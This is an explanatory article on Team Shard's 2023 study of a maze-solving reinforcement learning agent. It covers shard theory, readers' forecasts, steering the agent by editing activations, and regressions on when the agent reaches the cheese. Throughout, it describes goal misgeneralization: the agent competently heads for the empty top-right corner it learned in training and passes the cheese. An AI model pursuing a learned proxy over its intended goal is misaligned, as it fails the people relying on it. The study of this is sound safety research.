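# Team Shard's maze agent: the 2023 prediction exercise, the behavioral statistics and what they showed about shard theory

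## The maze agent and the theory it was used to test

Team Shard's maze agent is a neural network that steers a mouse through pictures of mazes toward a piece of cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it and a family of similar networks to study AI systems that stay competent in new surroundings but pursue the wrong goal. In early 2023 Alex Turner's research group, Team Shard, used this network to test shard theory, the view that training gives an agent many learned influences on its decisions, each stronger in some situations than in others, rather than one fixed goal. Before publishing its results, the group asked readers to write down their predictions. Some weeks later it published a statistical analysis of the agent's choices.

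In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares of the maze, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. In test mazes, the cheese can be anywhere. The agent often goes to it, but in some mazes it passes the cheese, sometimes very closely, and continues to the top-right corner, where there is nothing to collect. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) point to maze 59,195, where the agent gets within three squares of the cheese and then heads for the corner. They chose their example mazes for interest, so this one doesn't show how often the agent behaves this way. In the test mazes they analyzed statistically, the agent reached the cheese about seven times in ten. In some mazes it reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. The group admitted that it had at first dismissed these cases as exceptions because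 it expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal.

### How the agent learned

The network has 3.5 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of the previous layer, using the same rule everywhere, so one part of the image can affect distant parts only after several layers. At every step, the network receives a 64×64 pixel color image of the whole maze and returns probabilities for five actions: moving up, down, left or right, or staying still. The program then draws one action at random according to those probabilities.

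The network has no memory, so its output depends only on the current image, which always shows the entire maze. When the mouse passes the cheese, it does so because the network, given that image, assigns more probability to the moves that lead away. The mouse is not following through on a decision from the start of the maze, and the cheese is never out of sight.

Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that makes actions slightly more probable when they turn out better than estimated and limits the size of each update. The agent received a reward of +10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode. A discount factor of 0.999 per step slightly reduced the value of later rewards, so cheese *k* steps away was worth 10 × 0.999^*k*. Training ran for 200 million steps in 100,000 mazes and took about 30 hours on one graphics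 processor.

Turner, who writes on LessWrong as TurnTrout, later wrote in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* that the mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, with solid wall filling the rest of the image around the smaller ones. The mouse always starts at the bottom left of the usable part. The position of the maze's top-right corner in the image therefore depends on the maze's size, and in a 3×3 maze it is close to the middle. The mazes have no loops or cut-off areas, so the mouse can always get to the cheese, and there is exactly one direct route between any two squares.

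The networks in the family differ in where the cheese was placed during training. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) count 15 networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a paper that shares its title with the group's earlier post. Network *n* was trained with cheese only in the top-right *n*×*n* squares, for *n* from 1 to 15. (Langosco and colleagues themselves give the range as 1 to 16.) Team Shard mainly studied *n* = 5. With *n* = 1, the cheese is always in the corner during training, so a network could ignore the cheese, head for the corner and still reach it. With *n* = 5, a mouse that went straight to the corner would often miss the cheese by a few squares, so training favors heading for the corner during most of the route and for the cheese near the end.

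### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can fail in a new environment because it loses its competence, and wanders or gets stuck. It can also keep its competence and use it in pursuit of something other than what the training was meant to teach, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization. To make the distinction exact they compare two explanations of a path τ through the environment. On the "agent" explanation, the path comes from something that pursues a reward function *R*. On the "device" explanation, it comes from a fixed rule *d* that pursues nothing. Averaging over the candidates of each kind gives

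P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | *R*) · η(*R*), summed over reward functions *R*

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | *d*) · η(*d*), summed over rules *d*

where η is the weight that each candidate has before anyone looks at the path. A policy, meaning the rule by which a network picks its actions, misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment while its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation.

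Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that an agent had produced various artificial paths on a 20×20 grid. It was 0.9999 for paths that led directly to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they happened upon a memorized route. They concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so their diagnosis of the maze networks rests on watching where the mouse goes. When the cheese had always been in the corner square during training, the mouse later ignored cheese placed elsewhere and went to the corner. The researchers took the corner to be its learned goal, but allowed that some other goal might explain the same behavior. Placing the cheese within a larger region during training made the networks better at finding it anywhere in the maze, but the researchers were mildly surprised that the networks kept using location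 as a guide until the region was quite large.

The *n* = 5 agent fits this definition less well. It gets the cheese in most test mazes, so its reward is not low, and neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" alone describes its behavior. That made it a natural choice for testing a theory that says agents have several goals to begin with.

### Shard theory

Pope, Turner and colleagues developed the theory largely from the case of human beings in *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of forum posts that began in July of that year. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, illustrates the mechanism with a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Those thoughts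 then influence what the person does in similar situations later. A shard is a learned, situation-dependent influence of this kind.

*Shard Theory: An Overview* (Udell, 2022) applies the same reasoning to artificial networks. A reward strengthens the computations that were active shortly before it, making them more likely to run again when similar inputs return. Many computations contribute to a reward, so an agent that trains for long enough acquires many proxies for it. If this is right, a trained agent should have several goals, each active in certain contexts, and a researcher who knows the situations in which the agent was rewarded should be able to predict those contexts.

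Udell thought the attempt would probably not succeed. He described shards as the form that a utility function, a fixed measure of how good each outcome is, takes in an agent too limited to represent the whole function, rather than as an alternative to utility functions. This makes the theory harder to test than it may seem, because evidence of several context-dependent influences does not by itself rule out a utility function that combines them.

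Shard theory at least suggests what to look for in the maze agent. Because the mouse received reward only when it reached cheese near the top-right corner, one influence should draw it to the corner and another to the cheese. The cheese should attract the mouse most in test mazes that most resemble the training mazes, with the cheese close to both the mouse and the corner.

### Decision squares and two kinds of distance

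"Close" can mean two things in a maze, and much of the later argument depends on the distinction. For example, in a maze of 9×9 squares, with columns numbered from the left and rows from the bottom, the mouse starts at (1, 1) and the top-right free square is (9, 9). A corridor runs up the left edge to (1, 9) and then along the top to (9, 9). At (1, 3), a side passage branches off and runs right to (5, 3), up to (5, 5) and back left to the cheese at (3, 5). The other passages are dead ends and are irrelevant here.

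The decision square of this maze is (1, 3), where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner diverge. Up to that point both destinations require the same moves, so an observer can't tell from the mouse's moves which one it is heading for. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the way to the corner. Team Shard excluded those from its main statistics, along with mazes in which the cheese lay in the 5×5 training region.

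Path distance is the number of legal steps between two squares. From the decision square to the cheese, it is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two squares, ignoring walls. From the decision square to the cheese, it is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. The corner distance is the Euclidean distance from the cheese to the top-right free square, which is √(6² + 4²), or about 7.2. If the side passage instead went right to (3, 3) and then directly up to (3, 5), the path distance from the decision square to the cheese would fall from 8 to 4, but both Euclidean distances would stay the same.

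Udell named two competing accounts of what a trained agent comes to value, and they imply different behavior in this maze. In one, the agent comes to value a single stand-in for the reward. If that stand-in is the corner, the mouse at (1, 3) continues up the corridor however short the side passage is. If it is the cheese, the mouse always takes the side passage. In either case, exceptions would come only from the randomness in its moves.

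On the other account, the agent pursues reward itself. Cheese eight steps away is worth 10 × 0.999⁸, or 9.92, and cheese four steps away is worth 9.96, while the corner is worth nothing. A strict reward-seeker would take the side passage in both versions of the maze, and the real agent's visits to the empty corner are already evidence against this strict version. Turner, Mini and colleagues had a looser version in mind, a "classic RL agent" (RL stands for reinforcement learning) that responds only to path distance, because each further step discounts the cheese a little more. If training had also given the corner some value, such an agent might take either path at a decision square. The straight-line distance between the mouse and the cheese would still not affect its choice, as long as the number of steps stayed the same.

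This is why Euclidean distance became important to the project. Before the project began, Turner proposed only one behavioral experiment, which was to check whether straight-line distance to the cheese influences the agent even after controlling for path distance. The regressions gave that idea some support, though less than the group's first announcement suggested.

### The team and the order of publication

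Turner supervised the work through SERI MATS, a mentorship program for alignment researchers, in which Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer were his mentees. Mini built the maze editor and devised plots that show the agent's preferred direction at every square of a maze. The group reported that these plots quickly dispelled some mistaken ideas about the agent's behavior. Grietzer collected the data and did most of the statistics. Monte MacDiarmid, an independent researcher, contributed code and advice, and Udell helped write up the first results. Mrinank Sharma and Austin Meek became co-authors of the later paper, and Sharma drafted most of it.

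By January 2023, Turner had found that he could make the agent ignore the cheese in a handful of mazes by changing numbers inside the network as it ran. Around 1 March, with the first phase of experiments complete, he asked readers the prediction questions. The first results followed on 11 March and the fuller behavioral statistics on 20 April. The paper by Mini and colleagues appeared in October.

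## What readers and the team predicted, and which questions were answered

Turner, writing as TurnTrout, asked readers to predict the results before seeing them, to guard against hindsight bias. People who know a result tend to believe they would have expected it, and a written forecast lets them check. His team members had recorded their own forecasts throughout the project, and he offered readers the same chance. He asked them to copy the questions into a public comment, answer before reading anyone else's answers, and mention anything they already knew about the findings.

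Turner also asked readers not to treat the post's publication as evidence that the team's methods had worked, an inference they might have drawn because researchers seldom publish failures. He promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive or confirmed his first hunches. But he wrote the questions after the first phase of experiments, and their wording could also hint at the results. One question mentions, as an example, a positive activation that represents where the agent is trying to go, so that changing its value changes the mouse's route. About ten days later, the team reported almost exactly that. In a comment under the March post by Mini and colleagues, Turner said he had included some questions so that the team's findings wouldn't be obvious.

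The questionnaire opened with free-form questions about behavior, such as what the agent would do when the cheese was outside the training region. The questions that followed called for credences (stated probabilities) about editing the network, its internal goals, how readable its workings were, and whether its two outputs agreed. An appendix had questions about how various distances in the maze would affect the agent's choices.

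### Forecasts about the agent's goals

Readers had to divide 100% among three descriptions of the agent: it plans toward a single objective, it has several goals that different contexts activate, or it has "something else weirder" than both. Five people answered publicly with numbers.

| Respondent | Single objective | Several contextual goals | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had talked with the team about its results | 10% | 40% | 50% |
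| Expected filters that push and pull the mouse toward the corner | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Expected the mouse to mill around near the corner | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Expected several algorithms at once | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% |
| Had studied an agent for another game | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Four of the five respondents put the probability that the agent had learned a single objective at 10% or less, and the team agreed with them. In the October paper, Mini and colleagues concluded that the agent pursues multiple context-dependent goals, but only one respondent had given that option more than 50%. Three had given at least 50% to "something weirder".

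The respondent who answered 50% was mostly expressing general pessimism about people finding clean structure inside networks, even where it exists. The one who answered 99% expected the network to learn a method that spreads information outward from the cheese and the mouse, along with rules of thumb such as going to the top right first. The distance between mouse and cheese would determine which of these the network used. Another reader could easily describe that as several contextual goals. The questionnaire didn't define "weirder", so the 99% is hard to score as right or wrong.

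The respondent who answered 80% had worked on an agent for Heist, another game in the collection that supplies the mazes, and may have answered after the results were out. This person also gave an 85% chance that the team would conclude that the agent combined a cheese-seeking part and a corner-seeking part. The two answers are consistent only if both parts serve one objective or if the team's conclusion would be wrong.

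Readers agreed more in their written descriptions of the mouse's behavior than in their numerical predictions. Several expected the mouse to head for the top right and turn aside for nearby cheese. One guessed that the attraction to cheese might stop abruptly at about five squares. Another expected the mouse to find the cheese anywhere in very small mazes, but to go to the top-right region first in very large ones.

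### Making the agent ignore the cheese

The first editing question was whether the team could change activations so that the agent reached the cheese 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% less often, without reducing its visits to the corner by more than a quarter. Both reductions were relative to the agent's original rates, so an agent that had reached the corner in 50% of mazes would still have to reach it in at least 37.5%. Turner ruled out trivial methods, such as copying in the activations from an identical maze with the cheese at the top right.

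Three respondents gave credences of 85% to 92% for the 50% reduction and 25% to 60% for the 99% reduction. Two others found the question confusing. One of them thought Turner had excluded the interesting case, finding the smallest set of activations that needs copying.

The team's method was the first editing idea it tried. The network processes one image of the maze with cheese and one without, with the mouse at the start square in both. Subtracting the activations without cheese from those with cheese gives the cheese vector. In a toy network with two activations, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it would give a cheese vector of (1, 1). In the real network, the team computed it at a layer about halfway through, which has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of numbers, so the vector has 32,768 entries. The team then subtracted this one vector at every step of the mouse's journey:

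new activations = current activations − cheese vector

At the start square, the subtraction restores the activations of a maze without cheese. Once the mouse has moved, the activations are different, so the subtraction could have had no effect or made the mouse's behavior incoherent.

Mini and colleagues tested how the cheese vector changed the network's probability of moving toward the cheese at the decision square in 100 mazes. Subtracting the vector lowered this probability substantially, while adding it had little effect. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent instead, so the drop does not come from disturbance alone.

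Grietzer suggested that the subtraction stops the network from detecting cheese at one place in the image, and that strengthening the signal has no effect when the network already detects the cheese. This would explain why a vector from one maze also works in another, as long as the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. In many mazes the edited agent behaved exactly as it did when the cheese was removed from the image, but in a few it did not.

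These results make the lower thresholds look likely but don't settle the question, because readers forecast how often the mouse would reach the cheese and the corner, while the team's figures cover only one move at the decision square. The mouse may still reach the cheese after turning away from it there, or fail to reach it after turning toward it. Deciding between the 25% and the 60% for the highest threshold would require counts of arrivals, which neither the March post nor the October paper gives.

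### Sending the mouse to a chosen square

Turner also asked whether the team could easily steer the agent to a range of squares, in at least 75% of random mazes, by hand-editing no more than 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of activations. One respondent gave "not possible" a 75% probability, while three others gave it 7%, 15% and 20%. Those three had answered an earlier wording that lacked the 75%-of-mazes condition, so the figures are not directly comparable. For edits of at most 0.01%, the five probabilities ranged from 1% to 40%.

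While looking through the channels that the cheese vector affects, Grietzer found a way to steer the mouse. Channel 55 had positive numbers where the cheese was and negative numbers elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero, the agent pursued the cheese slightly but reliably less. Turner had a hunch that moving the positive numbers would move the mouse, and he was so excited that he tested it without first recording a forecast.

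The hunch was right. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often sent the mouse toward the corresponding part of the maze. That is one of 32,768 activations, or about 0.003%, well below the smallest threshold in the question.

How often the method works is harder to establish. Mini and colleagues measured what they call the normalized path probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to a square:

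P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/*t*)

Here πᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th correct move and *t* is the number of moves. Suppose a path takes four moves, with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The mouse's chance of following it without a mistake is 0.22, but the normalized path probability is 0.68.

In 13×13 mazes from which the team had removed the cheese, the average over all open squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels that seemed to track the cheese. Neither figure is a success rate. If each of twenty moves has a probability of 0.647, the chance of making all twenty is about one in 6,000. The mouse can pause or turn back and still arrive, so its real chance of arriving is higher, but it can't be calculated from these averages.

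Steering gets less reliable with distance from the route to the top-right corner, which the mouse tends to follow anyway, but the edits raised the path probability at every distance. The October measurements showed that larger mazes are harder to steer in, although in March, after looking at a few examples, the team had thought they might be easier. Moving the real cheese to the target square worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that the team did not find.

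One reader had put 75% on the team failing at a more specific task, sending the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time by editing under 10% of activations. When a participant in the exercise asked about this after publication, Turner said he had not run the statistics but guessed a success rate of 50% for the top left and about 14% for the bottom right, with around eleven activations changed. If his guesses were accurate, the forecast was correct only for the bottom right.

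None of this meets the questionnaire's test, which requires a count of the mazes in which the team could steer the mouse to a range of squares. An average over squares can't replace that count, because success on easy squares near the usual route may hide failures elsewhere. The question also didn't specify how many squares make a range or how reliably the mouse had to reach them. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute the 75% that one respondent put on "not possible". That respondent's reasoning still holds up well, including the suggestions that editing would be easy if an early channel tracked the cheese and that nudging the mouse in the right direction would be easier than bringing it to an exact square.

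### Channels that track the cheese

Respondents also predicted how easy the network would be to interpret. Four gave credences between 50% and 90% that there would be an obviously interpretable influence on the agent's decisions. The fifth gave 99% if detecting the cheese counted and 15% if the question was about the inputs to the later, fully connected layer. Credences for a "substantial number" of trivially interpretable channels ranged from 55% to 95%. One respondent thought that phrase too strong, but put 80% on the network having five such channels. Mini and colleagues looked at the activations for different cheese positions and identified 11 of the 128 channels at the halfway layer as tracking the cheese, though it is debatable whether 11 is a substantial number.

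The team tested what the eleven channels carry by running the network on one maze while replacing those channels' activations with activations from another. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should make no difference, while activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should often redirect the mouse. In 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely action at a decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11% when it was in the same place. The difference is good evidence that the channels mainly carry the cheese's position, though the 11% shows they also carry something else.

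An earlier measurement was less clear. Averaged over all open squares in 30 mazes, the action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the replacement activations came from mazes with cheese at random positions, and by 0.88% when they came from mazes with cheese in the same place. For eleven other channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. Turner thought the numbers were a bit weaker than he would expect if the channels depended only on cheese position. Averaging over every square can hide large changes at a few important ones, so the decision-square figures are probably more informative.

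The answer to the question about interpretable influences is therefore yes, at least if detecting the cheese counts. Readers disagreed more about whether one could change what the agent pursues without harming its general ability to solve mazes, giving probabilities from 12% to 80%. The mouse still moved competently in the successful examples of steering, but the team published no separate measure of that ability. The respondent who gave 12% had excluded edits that change where the network perceives the cheese, and the edits to channel 55 may do only that.

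### Questions for the team to judge

Two questions began with "we will conclude", so readers were predicting the team's own judgment, which would also settle the answer. One was whether the team would conclude that the agent combined at least two sub-policies, one roughly pursuing cheese and the other the top-right corner. Numerical answers ranged from 60% to 85%. One reader answered 60% but would have said 85% if "roughly" allowed for a sub-policy that pursues cheese only near the corner. The respondent who had put 99% on "something weirder" wrote "conclude what you want" instead of giving a number.

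The team answered this question differently in March and October. In March, Mini and colleagues called their original description of a cheese goal plus a corner goal a mistake, though they still thought the agent had some kind of top-right goal. The October paper says the network can pursue at least two objectives, the cheese and the corner, and mentions the mazes where it reaches neither only in a footnote. The forecasters who expected a yes were right under the question's wording, "at least two", even though the team had come to think the two-part description was too simple.

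The other question was whether further reinforcement learning would be a more promising way than editing to change how likely the agent was to go to the cheese. Three respondents answered 60%, 70% and 95%. The team got strong effects from simple edits, but neither the post nor the paper compares editing with further reinforcement learning. One reader had objected in advance that "more promising" had no clear meaning.

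### What remained unanswered

The network has a policy head, which gives the probability of each action, and a value head, which estimates future reward and which PPO uses during training. Turner asked how often the policy head's most likely action was also the one that led to the highest value estimate. He asked this separately for decision squares, for all positions in test mazes and for mazes like those in training. Respondents read the answer format differently. Some gave cumulative credences, so their credences fell as the threshold rose from 25% to 99.5% agreement. One respondent instead divided 100% among the five thresholds, and so gave "at least 50%" a higher credence than "at least 25%". Mini had computed the agreement between the two heads by March, but the team left the figures for a later publication, and the October paper doesn't contain them.

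MacDiarmid had worked on linear probes, but the March post announced those results for later as well. A linear probe is a simple model that tries to recover a piece of information from a weighted sum of activations. Readers put 60% to 80% on such probes recovering the cheese's position with more than 70% accuracy at the halfway layer. That seems likely, since the eleven cheese-tracking channels are at that layer, but they were found by eye, which does not give an accuracy figure.

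Respondents disagreed most about whether the agent could be retrained to pursue only cheese using less than 10% of the original computation. Two put the probability at 80% and 85%, another at 30%, and a fourth at 0.001%. The fourth argued that retraining would only make the agent's rules of thumb work in a broader range of mazes, and that a still broader range would confuse it again. Neither the March post nor the October paper reports an experiment that tested this. Turner acknowledged that the team did not have answers to all of its questions.

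### The team's own forecasts

TurnTrout promised to post the team's answers in a retrospective, and the March post repeated that a review of the team's predictions would follow. No such review appears to have been published, so readers can't compare the team's answers with their own or check its claims to have predicted results, such as the effect of Euclidean distance.

Mini and colleagues published a few of Turner's forecasts in the March post. Early in the project, when he had seen the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, he gave a 60% chance that the same kind of arithmetic could quickly remove or modify the values of language models without retraining. On 4 March he lowered this to 35%, because some other vectors had failed in the maze agent. Five days later he raised it to 65%, citing unpublished results and related work he had since learned about.

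Turner later claimed credit for this forecast, after Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude drew wide attention to steering language models through their activations. The claim has some merit, since he made the forecast before his group steered a language model by adding vectors. But he remembered it as 60% on the technique being "a big deal" for language models, which is broader than what he had written. The March post had warned that working at all was different from working deeply or reliably. Other researchers had also used vectors to steer language models in 2022.

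One commenter on the questionnaire asked whether the team had also recorded conditional forecasts, of the form "if my assumption holds, I expect this; if it does not, I expect that". Without them, a forecaster who turns out to be wrong can choose which assumption to give up and keep the favorite one, a problem that even a full retrospective would not have removed. For example, the question about goals asked how likely each description of the agent was, but not how likely each would be if shard theory were true and if it were false. The answers therefore can't show how far any outcome should have moved someone toward or away from the theory.

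## When the agent goes for the cheese: the regressions

Videos of the mouse gave Team Shard the impression that closeness mattered. The mouse seemed to go for the cheese more often when the cheese was nearby, and when either of them was near the top-right corner. In March 2023, the group tested this with logistic regression, a statistical method that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether the mouse reaches the cheese. The method multiplies each measured feature of a maze by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and turns the total *z* into a probability:

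*z* = intercept + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A negative coefficient on a distance means that the predicted chance of reaching the cheese falls as that distance grows, if the other features stay the same.

Mini and colleagues fitted their model to 8,000 random mazes and checked it on another 2,000. It was right in 83.3% of them, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 69.1%. Grietzer had started with eleven features, left each one out in turn, and kept the four whose removal made the predictions less accurate:

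- corner distance: −2.786
- path distance from the decision square to the cheese: −1.084
- Euclidean distance from the decision square to the cheese: −0.623
- Euclidean distance from the decision square to the 5×5 training region: +1.326

The last sign surprised the team. They had expected the mouse to go for the cheese more often, not less, when the decision square was near the training region, because that makes the situation more like training. The feature had the expected negative sign when they used it alone. They admitted they were confused, but leaving the feature out made the model noticeably worse.

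### Distances that move together

Dan Braun, a reader of the March post, warned that the coefficients of correlated features are hard to interpret and that even their signs can mislead, a problem called multicollinearity. If two distances are almost equal in every maze, a model with a coefficient of −1 for each makes almost the same predictions as one with −3 and +1, because both pairs add up to −2. Which pair the regression returns depends on chance variation in the sample. Grietzer's method of choosing features had a related weakness, since removing one of two near-duplicates barely reduces accuracy even when what they both measure matters a great deal.

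Grietzer and Turner, writing as Peli and Alex, responded on 20 April with *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*. They ran the agent once in each of 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4% of those mazes.

The regressions used eleven features, all of them distances. Ten were the path and Euclidean distances from the cheese to the top-right square, from the cheese to the training region, from the decision square to the top-right square, from the decision square to the training region, and from the decision square to the cheese. The eleventh was the distance from the cheese to the bottom-left corner of the whole image. The first regressions used one feature each. Each was fitted on 80% of the mazes and tested on the other 20%, and its accuracy was averaged over 1,000 random splits.

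Six features beat the baseline, all with negative coefficients. The other five scored between 70.8% and 71.3%, slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". They included all four distances from the decision square to the corner or the training region.

The path and Euclidean distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. Peli and Alex calculated variance inflation factors (VIFs) to measure how much such overlap affects the regression. A feature's VIF is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variation that the other features can predict. For these two distances alone, R² is 0.886², or 0.785, and the VIF is about 4.65. This makes the standard error of each coefficient about 2.2 times as large as it would be if the distances were uncorrelated. Peli and Alex treated VIFs above 4 as a warning.

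Mini and colleagues showed in the October paper that the overlap is far worse among all six successful features. The table gives each feature's accuracy when used alone, its VIF among the six, and its coefficient in a regression on all six, which was 84.1% accurate.

| Distance | Accuracy alone | VIF | Coefficient with all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to training region, Euclidean | 77.5% | 107.52 | +0.282 |
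| Cheese to top-right square, Euclidean (corner distance) | 77.3% | 107.96 | −2.522 |
| Decision square to cheese, Euclidean | 76.1% | 5.16 | −0.523 |
| Decision square to cheese, path | 75.4% | 5.43 | −1.200 |
| Cheese to training region, path | 73.5% | 8.01 | −0.003 |
| Cheese to top-right square, path | 73.2% | 7.88 | +1.142 |

On a statistician's advice, Peli and Alex looked for features whose regression coefficients kept the same sign when other features were added or removed. Corner distance and the two distances from the decision square to the cheese met this criterion. The coefficients of the other three features changed sign or fell almost to zero.

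### Where the two accounts disagree

The coefficient of −0.523 for Euclidean distance comes from the April post. The October paper gives +0.523, which would mean that visual closeness to the cheese makes the mouse less likely to reach it. The paper is probably missing a minus sign. All the other coefficients match, the same feature has a negative coefficient in every smaller model the team published for the *n* = 5 agent, and the paper includes the feature among those that never changed sign.

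The accounts also differ on whether the coefficient for corner distance keeps the same sign. Peli and Alex fitted regressions to 200 random subsets of their features and saw the sign flip a few times, while Mini and colleagues report no flips in 200 subsets of the six features. These results may come from separate runs with different sets of features. A few flips would not be alarming, because corner distance is almost interchangeable with the Euclidean distance to the training region, so a regression that includes both can divide the effect between them almost arbitrarily.

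A third disagreement is about which mazes the team used. In the April post, Peli and Alex mention only that each maze had to have a decision square. The October paper gives the same total of 5,239 mazes but adds that the team also discarded those with cheese in the training region. Some mazes with decision squares have cheese there, so the second rule should have lowered the total. The April post may have left out that rule, which TurnTrout had already stated in the questionnaire. If mazes with cheese in the training region stayed in, they would exaggerate the effect of corner distance, because the agent nearly always gets the cheese there.

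The team also found that the signs of the regression coefficients were stable over 2,000 random splits of the data. This is weaker support than 2,000 independent tests would give, because every split reuses the same mazes and any two fitting sets share most of their mazes. A fresh batch of mazes is a better check, and one of the three features did poorly on it.

### The three-feature model

With only the three stable features, the model was 82.4% accurate. It was wrong in 17.6% of mazes, compared with 28.6% for always guessing "cheese". Writing *C* for corner distance, and *S* and *E* for the path and Euclidean distances from the decision square to the cheese, the model is

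*z* = 1.355 − 1.405*C* − 0.577*S* − 0.516*E*

Neither the post nor the paper gives the units of the distances, but they can't be maze squares. In the 9×9 maze described earlier, *C* is 7.2, *S* is 8 and *E* is 2.8. With these values, the formula gives a *z* of about −15 and a chance of reaching the cheese of less than one in a million, but the real agent reached it in most mazes. The team must have rescaled the distances, most likely by standardizing them, which means expressing each value as a number of standard deviations above or below the average.

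If so, the mouse has about an 80% chance of reaching the cheese in a maze with average values for all three features (*z* = 1.355). Raising corner distance by one standard deviation lowers the chance to about 49%. The same increase in path distance alone lowers it to 69%, and in Euclidean distance alone to 70%. These two distances usually rise together, and raising both by one standard deviation lowers the chance to 57%.

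Peli and Alex then dropped each feature to see how much accuracy the model lost.

| Features in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without Euclidean distance to the cheese | 81.7% |
| Without path distance to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Corner distance only | 77.3% |
| Without corner distance | 75.9% |

Corner distance clearly carries information that the other two lack. The distance from the decision square to the cheese also matters, since adding either version of it to corner distance improves accuracy by more than four points. But once one version is in the model, the other adds very little. Dropping Euclidean distance lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, or about 37 of the 5,239 mazes.

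In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping Euclidean distance did not make the regression's predictions worse. Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner called this their biggest source of doubt about the feature, and it surprised them because their other qualitative results held up in the new batch. They concluded that they had strong evidence for corner distance and path distance but only weak evidence for Euclidean distance. Turner said he would no longer make the Euclidean effect a headline result, as the March post had done. Yet the main text of the October paper presents the effect as a sign that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. Mini and colleagues are more cautious in an appendix, but they mention a second dataset only to report that their conclusions held.

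A small Euclidean effect is still possible, partly because accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses 50%. A feature that moves the mouse's chances of reaching the cheese from 90% to 70% in many mazes may therefore not improve accuracy. Peli and Alex suspected that the effect would be clearer in the network's preferences at the decision square than in counts of cheese reached, but collecting that data would have taken much more work.

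### A discarded feature that may matter

The three features leave out some information that improves the regression's predictions. When Peli and Alex added the path distance from the cheese to the top-right square, accuracy rose to 84.1%. This feature had a coefficient of +1.099, though its coefficient is negative when used alone. They then added the Euclidean distance from the decision square to the training region, which raised accuracy only to 84.5%. The Euclidean distance had a coefficient of +1.239, and the coefficient for the path distance fell to +0.038. They declined to interpret these features because the signs flipped, the gains in accuracy did not add up, and no intuitive mechanism seemed to fit.

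The layout of the mazes suggests a mechanism. Since there are no loops, the route from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square:

steps from cheese to corner = steps from decision square to cheese + steps from decision square to corner

In the 9×9 example, this is 22 = 8 + 14. The model already includes the number of steps to the cheese, so this sum adds only the number of steps from the decision square to the corner. A positive coefficient means the mouse goes for the cheese more often when the corner is farther away. The Euclidean distance from the decision square to the training region measures much the same thing, which would explain why the effect shifted to that variable.

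In March, one commenter had offered a similar explanation for the puzzling sign. If a long walk to the cheese makes the mouse less likely to go there, a long walk to the corner should make it less likely to go to the corner. When the distance to the corner is the only variable in the regression, its sign is probably negative because a distant corner usually means a large maze, where the cheese also tends to be far from the corner. If this is right, the team discarded a real influence by rejecting features whose signs flip. The team describes no maze edits that test this explanation.

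### Edited mazes and the problem of stray steps

The regressions predict whether the mouse reaches the cheese, which is not quite the same as whether it chooses the cheese. The mouse's moves are partly random, so a longer path gives it more chances to stray. If it makes the right move 97% of the time, it has an 89% chance of making four right moves in a row, but a 78% chance of making eight. The mouse can sometimes recover from a mistake, but path distance could still predict success without affecting the network's preferences.

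To rule this out, Peli and Alex edited mazes by hand and looked only at the probability of the first move toward the cheese at the decision square. Later stray steps can't affect this probability. When they lengthened the path to the cheese without changing any Euclidean distances, the probability reliably fell. Mini and colleagues show one such pair of mazes, in which the longer path makes the agent far less likely to pursue the cheese.

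These edits are the best evidence that path distance has a causal effect, though the team doesn't report how many mazes it edited or how many edits, if any, failed. Peli and Alex describe their experience with editing path distance and corner distance as extensive but not rigorous. Euclidean distance to the cheese, the feature with the weakest statistical support, also has the weakest experimental support, because it is harder to change on its own and their few attempts had mixed results.

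### Why the corner matters so much

Vivek Hebbar, who had discussed the project with the team, asked why corner distance was so important. Convolutional layers apply the same filters across the whole image, so he found it surprising that cheese in one place would attract the mouse more than cheese in another. Someone replied that, by the same reasoning, the mouse's general tendency to go to the top right would be surprising too. Also, the network's last layers are fully connected, so they can treat different parts of the image differently.

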